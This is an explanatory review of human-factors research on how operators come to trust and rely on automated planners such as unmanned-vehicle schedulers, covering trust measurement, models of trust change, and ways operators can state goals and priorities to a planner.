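# Operator trust in automated planners and the effect of telling the planner one's goals

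## What does it mean for an operator to trust an automated planner?

An automated planner is software that produces a plan, schedule, route or task assignment for a person to approve, change or reject. That person is the operator, who supervises the planner and is responsible for the result. A navigation app is a simple example of a planner. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have mostly looked at harder cases, where conditions change quickly and a bad plan does serious damage.

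*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) simulates one such case, in which a single operator supervises four unmanned vehicles: two scout aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles search an area for moving targets, follow the ones they find and destroy the hostile ones. Only the operator may identify a target or approve a missile launch. The planner works out where each vehicle should go. When it finds a schedule that scores at least 5% better than the current one, a button on the operator's screen turns green and flashes. The operator can then compare the two schedules and accept, reject or modify the new one. Because other work is waiting, the operator has very little time for this, and certainly not enough to work through the alternatives by hand.

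### What the planner computes

A planner searches through possible plans for one with a high score. The formula that produces the score is the objective function, and it is usually a weighted sum of several quantities:

score(plan) = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

Each q is a quantity the software can calculate from the plan, such as the share of the search area that the vehicles will cover. Each w is a weight that sets how much that quantity counts. For example, the original planner in the four-vehicle simulation raised a schedule's score for each assigned task, with more credit for high-priority tasks, and lowered it for time lost switching vehicles between tasks. Designers normally choose both the quantities and the weights before any operator sees the system.

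The weights can decide which plan the planner proposes. Suppose plan A would cover 60% of the area and track 40% of the known targets, while plan B would cover 30% and track 90%. With a weight of 0.8 on coverage and 0.2 on tracking, A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.42, so the planner proposes A. If the weights are swapped and the vehicles, map and targets stay the same, A scores 0.44 and B scores 0.78, so the planner proposes B.

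No choice of weights helps with something that has no q. If the operator hears that fog is closing in on the coast, or that a commander will not risk losing the boat, both scores stay exactly where they were. Engineers call this brittleness: the planner weighs only what its designers put in, and its plans can be poor when something else turns out to matter. Adding more quantities only goes so far. Clare and colleagues cite a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network, whose developers doubted that anyone could write down a person's complete objective function in advance. People's evaluations are probably nonlinear, the developers argued, and the algorithm lacks some of the information it would need. (Losing a second vehicle may be far more than twice as bad as losing one, for instance, and a fixed weight per vehicle cannot express that.)

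A plan can be wrong because the planner had bad information, because its search missed a better plan, or because the plan is the best by the planner's objective function, the formula it uses to rank plans, but not by the operator's judgment. These problems look identical on the screen. Better sensors and faster algorithms would help with the first two, but not the third. Goal alignment is the degree to which the objective function ranks plans as the operator would. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, names a lack of goal alignment, together with misplaced trust and high workload, as a cause of poor performance and of "costly or deadly errors".

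### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action

Most of this field now starts from the definition of trust in *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will "help achieve an individual's goals in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability".

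The definition includes uncertainty and vulnerability because an operator who could verify every schedule would not need to trust the planner, and an operator with nothing to lose would have no reason to care. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) write in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that without uncertainty and vulnerability, certainty and control take the place of trust. The word "goals" matters at least as much. On this definition, an operator can think a planner is fast, accurate and free of faults and still not trust it, because it plans for goals other than the operator's.

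Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the planner's output, following it, or leaving it unchecked. Not everyone separates it from trust. A widely used definition from organisational research treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention, and some researchers define trust as the risky act itself. Lee and See object that many things besides trust affect what people do. They borrow a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a planner but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it and use it anyway. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) reviews experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which participants turned to unreliable automation during faults because they could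 no longer run the plant by hand. A researcher who defined trust as use would have to count those participants as trusting the automation.

### Calibration, overreliance and underreliance

Lee and See want designs to aim for calibration, a match between the operator's trust and what the automation can do, rather than for as much trust as possible. They also use the term for the match between reliance and ability. Trust that exceeds the planner's ability tends to lead to overreliance, where the operator follows the planner even when it is wrong or does worse than the operator would. Too little trust tends to lead to underreliance, where the operator ignores the planner even when it is right or does better.

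Operators outside the laboratory have both relied on automation too much and rejected it when it would have helped. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

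Older work uses the terms misuse and disuse, from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can show up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. They also used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effects on the people who still work alongside the machine. This term is useful because an operator's bad habits may start with a designer's or manager's decision.

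For a single plan, the possibilities are these:

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance (disuse) |
| **Planner is wrong** | Overreliance (misuse) | Appropriate rejection |

"Right" has to mean right by the operator's goals. If it meant only that the plan scored highest on the planner's own formula, an operator who rejected a plan because the formula left out the fog would count as underrelying. The table leaves out partial reliance, which is possible in the four-vehicle case because the operator can modify a schedule.

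Calibrated trust requires an ability to tell good plans from bad, not just accepting plans about as often as the planner is right. If a planner is right in 80 cases out of 100 and an operator accepts 80 of the plans at random, then on average the operator accepts 64 good plans and 16 bad ones, and rejects 16 good plans and 4 bad ones. That makes 68 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 the operator would have made by accepting every plan.

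Lee and See describe this finer kind of match with two terms, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of the machine's ability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the machine or a particular moment. An operator whose trust is highly specific might trust the planner's search routes and distrust its fuel estimates, or trust it only in clear weather.

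### How researchers measure trust

Researchers cannot observe an attitude such as trust directly, so they mostly ask operators about it. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray, who ran some of the early experiments on trust in automation, had operators of a simulated process plant rate the machinery. Their model of trust added together six components: predictability, dependability, faith, competence, responsibility and reliability.

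The most widely used questionnaire came a little later. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) thought earlier questionnaires depended too much on their authors' theories, so in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* they tried to build one from the way people use words. Seven graduate students of linguistics and English picked out the words connected with trust from a long list. Another 120 people rated how closely those words related to trust or distrust. Then 30 people judged how similar the 30 most strongly related words were to each other, comparing all 435 pairs. The researchers grouped the words by similarity and wrote a statement for each group. The questionnaire has 12 statements, including "The system is deceptive", "The system is reliable" and "I am confident in the system", which people rate from 1 to 7.

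One reason for caution about the scale is that the people who helped to build it were thinking about automated systems in general, and had not just used a particular one. *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of research questionnaires, found no account of how the words became statements and could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, by Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, found that the original form pushes answers upward. This bias matters most when a researcher takes a score on its own, such as 5 out of 7, as proof that people trust a system. Comparing two groups who fill in the same form is safer.

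The scale has done better in more recent tests. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, gave 270 people a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that performed either well or badly. Trust scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the systems that performed well, a very large gap. The scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system, even after accounting for their general tendency to trust machines. But the participants only read about the systems, and the study measured what they intended to do. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions.

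The full twelve-statement questionnaire is too long to give an operator in the middle of a mission, so researchers usually give it at the end of a session, which hides any changes in trust along the way. The alternative is a short rating after each trial, often a single question the researcher wrote. Kohn and colleagues warn against using unvalidated questions, because different questions may capture different parts of trust, making results hard to compare. McGrath and colleagues offer a compromise, a version with three statements: that the respondent is confident in the system, that the system is reliable, and that the respondent can trust it.

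### How researchers measure reliance

Researchers can observe and measure how much an operator relies on a planner. The obvious measure is the acceptance rate, the share of proposed plans that the operator accepts. Others are how often the operator overrides the planner and how much time the operator spends monitoring it.

Even so, it is not always clear whether a count of an operator's actions reflects trust. Balfe and colleagues observed 21 experienced UK rail signallers supervising Automated Route Setting (ARS), a program that sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. An observer noted each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes, and the signallers then filled in a trust questionnaire. Those who intervened least agreed more strongly with the statement "I trust ARS" than those who intervened most, and they also reported a better understanding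 of how it worked. The researchers found no difference in trust between the signallers who monitored the program most and those who monitored it least.

The comparison on intervention involved just 13 people. Balfe and colleagues tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity, so chance alone would produce about three differences at the usual threshold. They found nine, which is hard to attribute to chance, though any single one remains uncertain. The better reason to take the study seriously is that its participants were working signallers with at least five years on the system, while most of the literature relies on novices in a simulator.

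Balfe and colleagues count every intervention as disuse, which seems too broad. When a signaller steps in because the program is about to make a bad decision, the intervention belongs in the bottom right of the table, with appropriate rejection. An acceptance rate also doesn't show whether operators' decisions were appropriate. If it rises from 60% to 80%, operators are relying on the planner more, but whether that is an improvement depends on which plans they have started to accept.

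Researchers can measure how accurately operators judge plans by independently assessing each plan's quality, then counting how often operators accept the good plans and the bad ones. Of the measures here, this one bears most directly on calibration. It is easier to obtain in an experiment, where the researcher can plant a flawed plan, than on a working railway. Researchers can also make the automation worse partway through and see whether people notice. Jian and colleagues proposed this as a test of their scale, on the grounds that ratings and reliance should fall together as a system's performance degrades.

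### Why confidence and satisfaction are not trust

Studies of planners often measure something close to trust and then draw conclusions about trust. In the four-vehicle experiment, for example, Clare and colleagues asked participants after each mission to rate their workload, performance and confidence, and their satisfaction with the planner's plans, each from 1 to 5. They didn't ask about trust, yet they describe the ratings as a way to evaluate "confidence and trust" and suggest that planners of this kind could "engender operator trust".

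Operators can have confidence in the planner or in themselves. Confidence in the planner is very close to trust, and Jian's questionnaire includes it. But in experiments with the pasteurisation plant, operators who had more confidence in their own ability than in the automation were more likely to do the job by hand. So if a new interface raises "confidence" in a survey that doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, the change could mean more reliance on the planner or less.

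Trust concerns what the planner will do next, when the operator cannot be sure, while satisfaction with a plan is a judgement about something the operator has already seen. An operator might be pleased with a schedule after spending ten minutes correcting it, but have learned never to accept one uncorrected. Satisfaction and trust will often rise and fall together, so a satisfaction rating is some evidence about trust, but weaker evidence than an answer to a direct question about it.

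### The hypothesis

In this literature, the idea that stating goals builds trust can be traced to Hanson and colleagues, who studied operators scheduling several unmanned aircraft with the help of an algorithm. By Clare and colleagues' account, the operators wanted to know why the algorithm recommended what it did, and they thought less about optimising numbers than about their overall goals. Hanson and colleagues argued that letting users communicate those goals to the algorithm would increase their trust and produce plans closer to what they wanted. They based this proposal on watching operators who had no way to tell the algorithm their goals.

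Goal communication is any means by which an operator tells a planner what to aim for, avoid or put first. The hypothesis is that operators who can state their goals to a planner trust it more, use it more and use it better. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, and use with acceptance and override rates. To show that operators use the planner better, they have to show that operators accept good plans and reject bad ones more accurately, or that the work itself comes out better. Any one of the claims could be true without the others. For example, an operator who has just set the planner's priorities might trust it more and accept more of its schedules, including flawed ones that a more suspicious operator would have caught.

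## How does trust in a planner grow, fall and recover?

An operator's trust in a planner changes with experience, whether or not the operator states a goal, so a test of the hypothesis has to separate the effect of stating goals from changes that would have happened anyway. Much of what researchers know about those changes comes from experiments that Muir, Moray and John Lee ran with a simulated pasteurisation plant in the 1980s and 1990s. Their operators supervised pumps and heaters, not planners, and the operator and the machine always had the same goal, to pasteurise as much milk as possible. The experiments can therefore show how trust responds to faults, but not how it responds to a machine that works well towards the wrong goal.

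### The milk plant experiments

In the simulation, raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk that gets hot enough goes to the output vat, cooler milk returns for another pass, and overheated milk goes to waste. The operator can type in flow rates for the pump or switch the pump to automatic.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested how trust responds to different kinds of error. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, describes and repeats the experiment. In the original, six male engineering students used a pump that delivered exactly the flow requested, too much by a constant proportion, or an amount that varied randomly around the request. The pump's display was likewise accurate, consistently wrong or randomly wrong, which gave nine versions of the pump. The students rated their trust as they went along.

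The operators' trust in the pump depended mainly on how competent it seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, including errors that had no effect on how much milk the plant produced. Random errors reduced trust more than constant ones. Lee and See report more generally that a small fault with unpredictable results can reduce trust more than a large fault that is always the same. An operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 10% too much. If this carries over to planners, operators may trust a planner that always underestimates travel times by the same amount more than one that is usually right but occasionally very wrong.

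Muir and Moray found that distrust spread from one function of an automatic pump to another, but not to separate machines in the same plant. They also found that operators used the pump more and watched it less when they trusted it.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee's 1992 dissertation, followed trust over time. It covers four experiments on a similar plant with three automatic controllers. Moray supervised the dissertation, and he and Lee published much of the work as articles in 1992 and 1994. In the first experiment, the effect of a fault on trust spread over several trials. After a brief fault, trust fell and then recovered. With a lasting fault, it kept falling until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it. Lee and See call this slowness inertia. They describe it with an exponential curve, in which most of the loss of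 trust occurs at once and the rest over the following trials.

Trust did not always return to its earlier level, even when the automation improved. Lee and See suggest this was partly because operators had stopped using the automation. A person who runs the pump by hand can't see how well the automatic pump would have done, and so misses evidence that might have corrected their distrust. But Jieun Lee cites several driving studies in which trust recovered fully after a failure. In one, by Kraus and colleagues, trust dipped just after the car asked the driver to take over, then went on rising as the car drove without error.

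Planners probably fall somewhere between the two. An operator who rejects a schedule never sees how it would have worked, but can still examine it and the next one. How much the operator can learn this way depends on how easy it is to recognise a good schedule without trying it.

### Trust against self-confidence

In the second of John Lee's experiments, operators tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than their own ability to do the job by hand, and manual control when they trusted themselves more. Trust in the machine alone did not explain when they switched to automatic control, but trust and self-confidence together predicted it better. A statistical model based on ratings of both, together with each operator's personal bias, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. Trust and self-confidence do not explain all of that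 variation, because the model also uses the personal biases and earlier values in the series to predict later ones. A third experiment with different faults gave similar results.

Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See describe a study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. They also describe drivers using an imperfect navigation aid, whose errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a city they knew than among those in a city they didn't.

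Operators can also be slow to hand over control when they should. In Lee and Moray (1992), *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, very few operators switched to automatic when disturbances made the plant hard to run by hand. The others kept manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual when faults made automatic control impossible.

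The comparison between trust and self-confidence fared less well in one of Jieun Lee's repeats, which used twelve engineering students and had usable data from ten. Across 90 sessions, operators ran the pump automatically 31% of the time when they rated their trust above their self-confidence, and 25% of the time when they rated it below. The difference is in the expected direction, but small. In the other repeat, three of the nine operators in the analysis used only manual control and three used only the automatic pump, so changes in their trust could not have changed their choices. Average trust was about 80 out of 100 in both repeats, yet operators in one left the pump on automatic 64% of the time and operators in the other only 27%. (In the original experiment the figure was 12%.)

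In experiments on goal communication, setting a planner's priorities may make operators both trust the planner more and feel more capable of planning themselves. If both ratings rise by the same amount, comparing them predicts no change in how much operators rely on the planner.

### Performance, process and purpose

Operators can have different reasons for trusting a machine. Lee and See sort them into three bases of trust:

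- Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it has been and how well it achieves the operator's goals.
- Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for what they intended.

An operator might trust a route planner because its last twenty routes were good, because its search method makes sense, or because its designers built it to protect the vehicles, which the operator also wants.

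The planner's goals fall under purpose, one of the three bases of trust. In research on trust between people, the equivalent is benevolence, which one widely cited account describes as the extent to which the other party's motives align with one's own. A machine has no motives, but Lee and See argue that it embodies its designers' intentions. The three bases are hard to separate in practice. The objective function expresses the planner's purpose, but it is also part of the algorithm, and an operator who dislikes the resulting plans will experience the mismatch in goals as poor performance.

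People also use one basis for trust to judge another. If a planner's designers say it puts the boat's safety first, the operator will expect cautious routes, and a route through fog will look worse than it would have without the claim. Lee and See cite research which found that trust suffered particularly when managers' actions conflicted with their stated intentions. They also cite research on personal relationships in which trust based on understanding someone's motives was less fragile than trust based only on reliability. The same may not be true of planners, because an operator who knows a planner's weights doesn't necessarily know what plans they will lead to.

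Muir and Moray found that faith that the pump would cope in future was the best predictor of operators' overall trust early on, followed by dependability and then predictability. They had expected the opposite order, which trust between people was thought to follow. Lee and See explain the finding by the information operators had at each stage. A new operator has read what the machine is for but has hardly seen it run, so trust has to rest mostly on the machine's purpose. That would make the first hours with a planner a good time to tell operators about its goals.

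The evidence for any particular order is weak. When Jieun Lee repeated the experiment, dependability was the best predictor at almost every stage, and the journal article *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) reports the same result. These analyses compare ratings from about ten people or fewer, who often gave very similar answers to the different questions. It's safer to conclude that trust can, rather than must, rest on purpose before there is any record of performance.

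### What operators bring with them

Operators trust a planner to some degree before they use it. Jieun Lee summarises a review by Hoff and Bashir, who looked at studies published between 2002 and 2013 and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, risk and mood. Learned trust comes from what the operator knows about the system, at first from its reputation and their experience of similar systems, and later from using it.

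Small initial differences in trust can grow. Lee and See give the example of two operators, one of whom trusts a machine just enough to switch it on. That operator sees it work and trusts it more, while the other keeps working by hand and may come to trust it less. Researchers comparing people who can tell a planner their goals with people who can't therefore need to measure how much each group trusted the planner beforehand, or assign people to the groups at random in large enough numbers.

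### A model of disappointed expectations

In Clare's mathematical model of the four-vehicle simulation, trust responds to the gap between what operators expect and what they see. The model adapts an earlier one by Gao and Lee, in which trust moves gradually from an initial level towards the operator's perception of the automation's ability. Clare's main change was to make that perception depend on the operator's expectations.

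The model measures performance as the rate at which the vehicles search new parts of the map. Operators notice changes in this rate only after a delay. Their expectations also move gradually towards what they perceive. At any moment the gap is

gap = (expected performance − perceived performance) / expected performance

The model turns the gap into perceived capability, a number between 0 and 100%, by means of an S-shaped curve:

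perceived capability = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−12 × (gap − 0.13)))

In Clare's four-vehicle simulation, 12 sets the steepness of the curve and 0.13 sets its midpoint. If the vehicles search as fast as the operator expects, the gap is zero and perceived capability is about 83%. If the operator expects 10 map cells a second and perceives 8.7, the gap is 13% and perceived capability falls to 50%. At 7 cells a second, the gap is 30% and perceived capability is only about 12%. A fairly modest gap therefore removes most of the planner's perceived capability, and a wider one can lower it only a little more.

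Trust then follows perceived capability with a delay:

change in trust per second = (perceived capability − trust) / time constant

The time constant is the time trust takes to cover about 63% of the distance to a new level. Suppose an operator's trust is 80%, perceived capability drops to 40% and stays there, and the time constant is 5 minutes. After 5 minutes, about 37% of the 40-point gap remains, so trust is about 55%. After 10 minutes it is about 45%.

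Clare estimated the time constant by adjusting the model until it matched data from earlier missions. The best fit was 60 seconds for the operators who covered the most ground and 445 seconds for those who covered the least. (In Gao and Lee's model, confusingly, a larger time constant means faster change.) With the same invented drop in perceived capability, the difference looks like this:

| Time after the drop | Trust, time constant 60 seconds | Trust, time constant 5 minutes | Trust, time constant 445 seconds |
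|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 minute | 55% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 minutes | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| 10 minutes | 40% | 45% | 50% |

The model also estimated that the better operators began with trust of 26% and the weaker ones with 91%. Low trust made sense because the planner's search was far from perfect. In a test mission where the operator accepted every schedule and never intervened, the vehicles covered 56% of the area, compared with an average of 77% for the best group.

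These estimates are suggestive at best. Nobody had measured trust during the missions that Clare used, so the fitting procedure inferred it from the area covered, the operators' workload and how often they intervened, while adjusting several other unknown quantities. The model matched area coverage very closely but did much worse on interventions, the behaviour that trust is supposed to explain. When Clare fitted the model to the 60 missions one at a time, the estimated time constant ranged from 1 second to 1,200 seconds, the length of a full mission. A range that wide suggests that the data provide little information about how quickly any one operator's trust changed. In a later experiment, Clare tried to raise or lower operators' initial trust and did collect trust ratings.

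The model also uses an S-shaped curve to link trust to behaviour. Operators who trust the planner less create more search tasks, which are instructions to send a vehicle to a chosen place. With Clare's settings, a fall in trust from 80% to 55% raises the number of search tasks only from 2.0 to 2.4 every two minutes, but at 25% trust it is almost 5. A study that counted only interventions could therefore miss a real change in trust on the flat part of the curve, where reliance barely changes.

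Operators in the model can get used to a bad planner because their expectations adjust. If performance drops and stays lower, expectations eventually fall to match it, which closes the gap and brings perceived capability back up to 83%. Trust also recovered under lasting faults in the milk plant, but there operators had learned to manage the fault, while in the model they only need to expect less.

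These equations barely account for the operator's goals. Performance means area searched, so the model would treat an operator who cared mainly about tracking targets the same as one who cared about coverage. A larger early version also included how often operators changed the planner's objective function, but Clare removed that part after finding no evidence that such changes affected the area covered.

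### A model that counts successes and failures

In another model, trust changes with each recommendation, and a recommendation counts as a success only if it served the operator's own goals. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses this model in an experiment on planners that learn an operator's priorities from their choices. The participant searches a series of buildings that may contain gunmen. At each building, the planner recommends either going straight in or waiting about 15 seconds for an armoured robot. A participant who meets a gunman without the robot loses 5 points of health.

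The model represents trust as a Beta distribution, a probability curve for a quantity between 0 and 1. Two numbers, alpha and beta, set its shape. They act as running totals of good and bad experience, and the average level of trust is

mean trust = alpha / (alpha + beta)

Each success adds a fixed amount to alpha, and each failure adds a different fixed amount to beta. The starting values represent initial trust, and all these numbers can vary from person to person.

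Suppose alpha is 8 and beta is 2, so mean trust is 0.80. A success adds 1 to alpha and a failure adds 3 to beta. After one failure, trust is 8/13, or 0.62. One success raises it only to 9/14, or 0.64. It takes twelve successes in all to get back to 0.80, at 20/25. This fits the finding in Lee and See's review that bad experiences with automation affect trust more than good ones do.

The next failure would do less harm, taking trust from 0.80 to 20/28, or 0.71, because the totals are larger. In this model, a long history makes trust harder to move in either direction. If an operator counts failures three times as heavily as successes, trust in a planner that succeeds in 80 cases out of 100 eventually settles near 0.57. To keep trust at 0.80, the planner would have to succeed about 92% of the time.

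Since alpha and beta are sums, the order of events doesn't affect the final level of trust. Ten successes followed by five failures lead to the same trust as five failures followed by ten successes. That conflicts with evidence in Lee and See that first impressions last, and that automation which starts badly and improves earns less trust than its later record deserves. Clare's trust equation doesn't explain this either, because it gives recent experience the most weight. To explain lasting first impressions, a model probably needs the feedback described earlier, in which distrust stops people from using the automation and so from finding out that it has improved.

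Bhat and colleagues judge whether a recommendation succeeded by comparing the recommended action with the alternative, using the operator's own weights on health and time. Suppose the planner recommends using the robot and there is a gunman inside. Waiting takes 15 seconds and saves 5 points of health. For most people that is a success. For an operator who cares enough about speed, going straight in would be better even with the injury, so the model records a failure. In this model, better goal alignment should therefore raise trust in the planner by turning some failures into successes. Because the model assumes this relationship, it can't be used as evidence that the relationship exists.

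The model also shows why acceptance is a poor stand-in for trust. The probability that the operator accepts a recommendation is

trust + (1 − trust) × q

where q is the probability that the operator would have chosen the same action without the recommendation. If trust is 0.62 and the operator would have made the same choice half the time, the operator accepts 81% of recommendations. If the operator would have made it 90% of the time, acceptance rises to about 96% with no change in trust. A planner that shares the operator's priorities will often recommend what the operator was going to do anyway, and operators will accept more of its plans for that reason alone.

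### Does trust drive reliance?

Both models assume that trust changes what operators do. But a planner's reliability might increase both trust and use, without either affecting the other. In that case, raising trust without improving the planner would not make operators use it more.

Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, tested whether trust plays a causal role in reliance, because some earlier experiments had supported this and others had not. In their study, 32 people supervised a swarm of drones that recommended whether to collect possible targets. The researchers varied the reliability of the recommendations and recorded participants' trust and whether they accepted the recommendations. Using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through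 a third, they found that a significant part of the effect of reliability on reliance passed through trust.

We would expect that result if trust drives reliance, but it doesn't prove that it does, because the researchers controlled the swarm's reliability, not the participants' trust. Participants who noticed that the recommendations were good could have become both more trusting and, separately, more willing to accept them, and the analysis would probably still have indicated that trust drove acceptance.

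More convincing evidence comes from changing people's beliefs about a machine without changing the machine. Lee and See describe an experiment by Bliss and colleagues on warning systems. People normally respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but this effect disappeared when they heard gossip that understated the false-alarm rate. The warnings were no more reliable, so the change in behaviour must have come from what people believed, although belief about a false-alarm rate is only part of trust.

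Muir and Moray found a high correlation between trust and use of the automatic pump in the milk plant, but in Jieun Lee's repeat with ten operators, the correlation across 90 sessions was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. Much of the difference may be because some operators stayed in one mode whatever happened. Trust probably does affect reliance, but only where operators are really choosing between the machine and themselves, and habit and self-confidence can easily hide the effect.

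In the swarm experiment, a more reliable swarm made participants better at accepting good recommendations and worse at rejecting bad ones. They had good reason to trust it more, but they seem to have also trusted it more when it was wrong.

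## How can an operator tell a planner what the goals are?

Before researchers can test whether stating goals changes trust, they have to give operators a way to state them. Miller (2005), in *Delegation Architectures*, starts from how people delegate to each other. A manager gives a subordinate a task with stated aims and limits, leaves the subordinate some freedom over the method, and remains responsible for the result. In Miller's view, operators should be able to instruct unmanned vehicles the same way, in as much or as little detail as they want.

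### Five kinds of delegation

Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, and each gives the subordinate a different duty. The examples in this table are invented and involve an operator who supervises vehicles searching a bay.

| What the operator gives | Example | What the planner must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal, meaning a state of the world to bring about | Find every boat in the bay | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
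| A plan, meaning a series of actions | Search the north shore, then the harbour, then return | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| Things to avoid | Keep out of the fog | Avoid them if possible, or report that it can't |
| Things to include | Pass over the lighthouse on the way | Include them if possible, or report that it can't |
| A policy, meaning priorities among outcomes | Tracking matters three times as much as searching | Find the plan that does best under the policy |

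The difference between a goal and a plan matters most when something goes wrong. If the boats have all left the harbour, a planner told to find them should send the vehicles elsewhere, but a planner told to search the harbour should still search it. An operator who gives a plan is therefore responsible for checking that it will achieve the goal.

A policy is the only one of the five that doesn't require the planner to report failure, presumably because it sets no standard that a plan could fail to meet. When all the available plans are bad, the planner proposes the least bad one. The operator may not realise how little that plan achieves unless the screen also shows how it does on each quantity.

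Operators can combine the five methods. For example, they might name a goal, rule out one route and leave the rest to a policy. Policies are particularly useful when operators must give orders well in advance, for situations that nobody can predict in detail.

### Playbook: from a one-word order to a detailed plan

Miller and colleagues built several versions of an interface called Playbook, named after a sports team's book of rehearsed plays. A coach calls a play by name, and the players already know roughly what to do. One prototype was for planning unmanned combat aircraft missions, and Miller describes how an operator would use it to attack an airfield.

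The operator begins by choosing "Airfield Denial" from a list of three missions. A team of trained pilots would know from that name that the mission involves a flight in, an attack and a flight out, perhaps with a strike on the air defences before or during the attack. Playbook stores the same knowledge as a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks, so the operator doesn't have to explain it.

The operator has to give the planner more than the name, as they would with human pilots. They also have to mark four points on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator can then press "Finish Plan", and the planning software works out the rest, including which aircraft to send. As few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

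An operator who wants more control can specify the parts of a mission in increasing detail. For the flight in, the operator can choose whether the aircraft fly in formation or spread out, limit their altitude at take-off, and set the places they pass through. At each level of detail, the menus offer only options feasible at that moment. The operator can continue down to actions that the aircraft's own control software can carry out, or stop at any level and leave the rest to the planner. If the operator picks a target too far away for the aircraft's fuel, the planner has to report that it can't find a workable plan.

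Choosing "Airfield Denial" counts as giving a plan because Playbook stored tasks, not the goals behind them. An operator could order the mission but couldn't tell the software to put the airfield out of action by whatever means worked best. The prototype also didn't let operators prohibit actions, such as flying through a particular valley, though Miller expected this to be easier to add than goals.

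### Setting priorities with weights

Miller's team built a separate system that used policies to divide up the capacity of a battlefield communications network. A commander wrote rules that assigned an importance to each kind of request. For example, requests for weather information might get 0.2, while requests to send weather information from a particular satellite to a particular division for a reconnaissance task might get 0.8. The software used the first rule that matched a request, so commanders had to put the most specific rules first.

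Each senior commander could have their own policies and decide how to combine them with those of the commander below. In one example, a commander values a request at 0.9. The next commander up values it at 0.5 and overrides the first figure. The commander above that values it at 0.7 and averages this with the 0.5, so the request goes to the network with an importance of 0.6. The first commander stated the goal clearly and the software interpreted it correctly, but the network still used 0.6 instead of 0.9.

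For a planner that already scores plans with a weighted sum, the simplest way to state priorities is to change the weights. In this simplified example, the operator can switch two priorities on or off. A priority has a weight of 1 when it is on and 0.05 when it is off. Plan A covers 60% of the search area and tracks 1 of 4 known targets. Plan B covers 30% and tracks 3 of 4. With only area switched on, plan A scores

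1 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.61

and the other scores follow in the same way:

| Switched on | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Planner proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area only | 0.61 | 0.34 | A |
| Tracking only | 0.28 | 0.77 | B |
| Both | 0.85 | 1.05 | B |

The small weight on a priority that is turned off breaks ties. If two plans cover the same area, the planner will still choose the one that tracks more targets.

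With both priorities on, the operator gets the same plan as with tracking alone. Plan B's lead in tracking is 50 percentage points and plan A's lead in area is only 30, so tracking decides the result. Equal weights also fix an exchange rate that the operator may never have thought about, in which tracking one more target is worth as much as searching another quarter of the map. Plan A would win only if area had more than about 1.67 times the weight of tracking. Switching on area alone gives it 20 times the weight of tracking, which is more than enough, but an operator who wants area to count twice as much as tracking can't say so with the two switches. (Switching both off gives the same ranking as switching both on, because only the ratio between the weights affects the ranking.)

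Clare and colleagues tested radio buttons, which allow one priority at a time, and check boxes, which allow several. Sliders would let operators set any ratio between priorities, but operators have no obvious way to know whether 1.5 or 2 is right without seeing the resulting plans.

### Asking "what if?"

Many people who can't put a number on a priority can still say which of two plans they prefer. A what-if query lets the operator change a priority or requirement, look at the resulting plan, and decide whether to adopt it. In the example above, an operator could ask what would happen if the planner tracked three targets instead of one, and learn that this would halve the search coverage.

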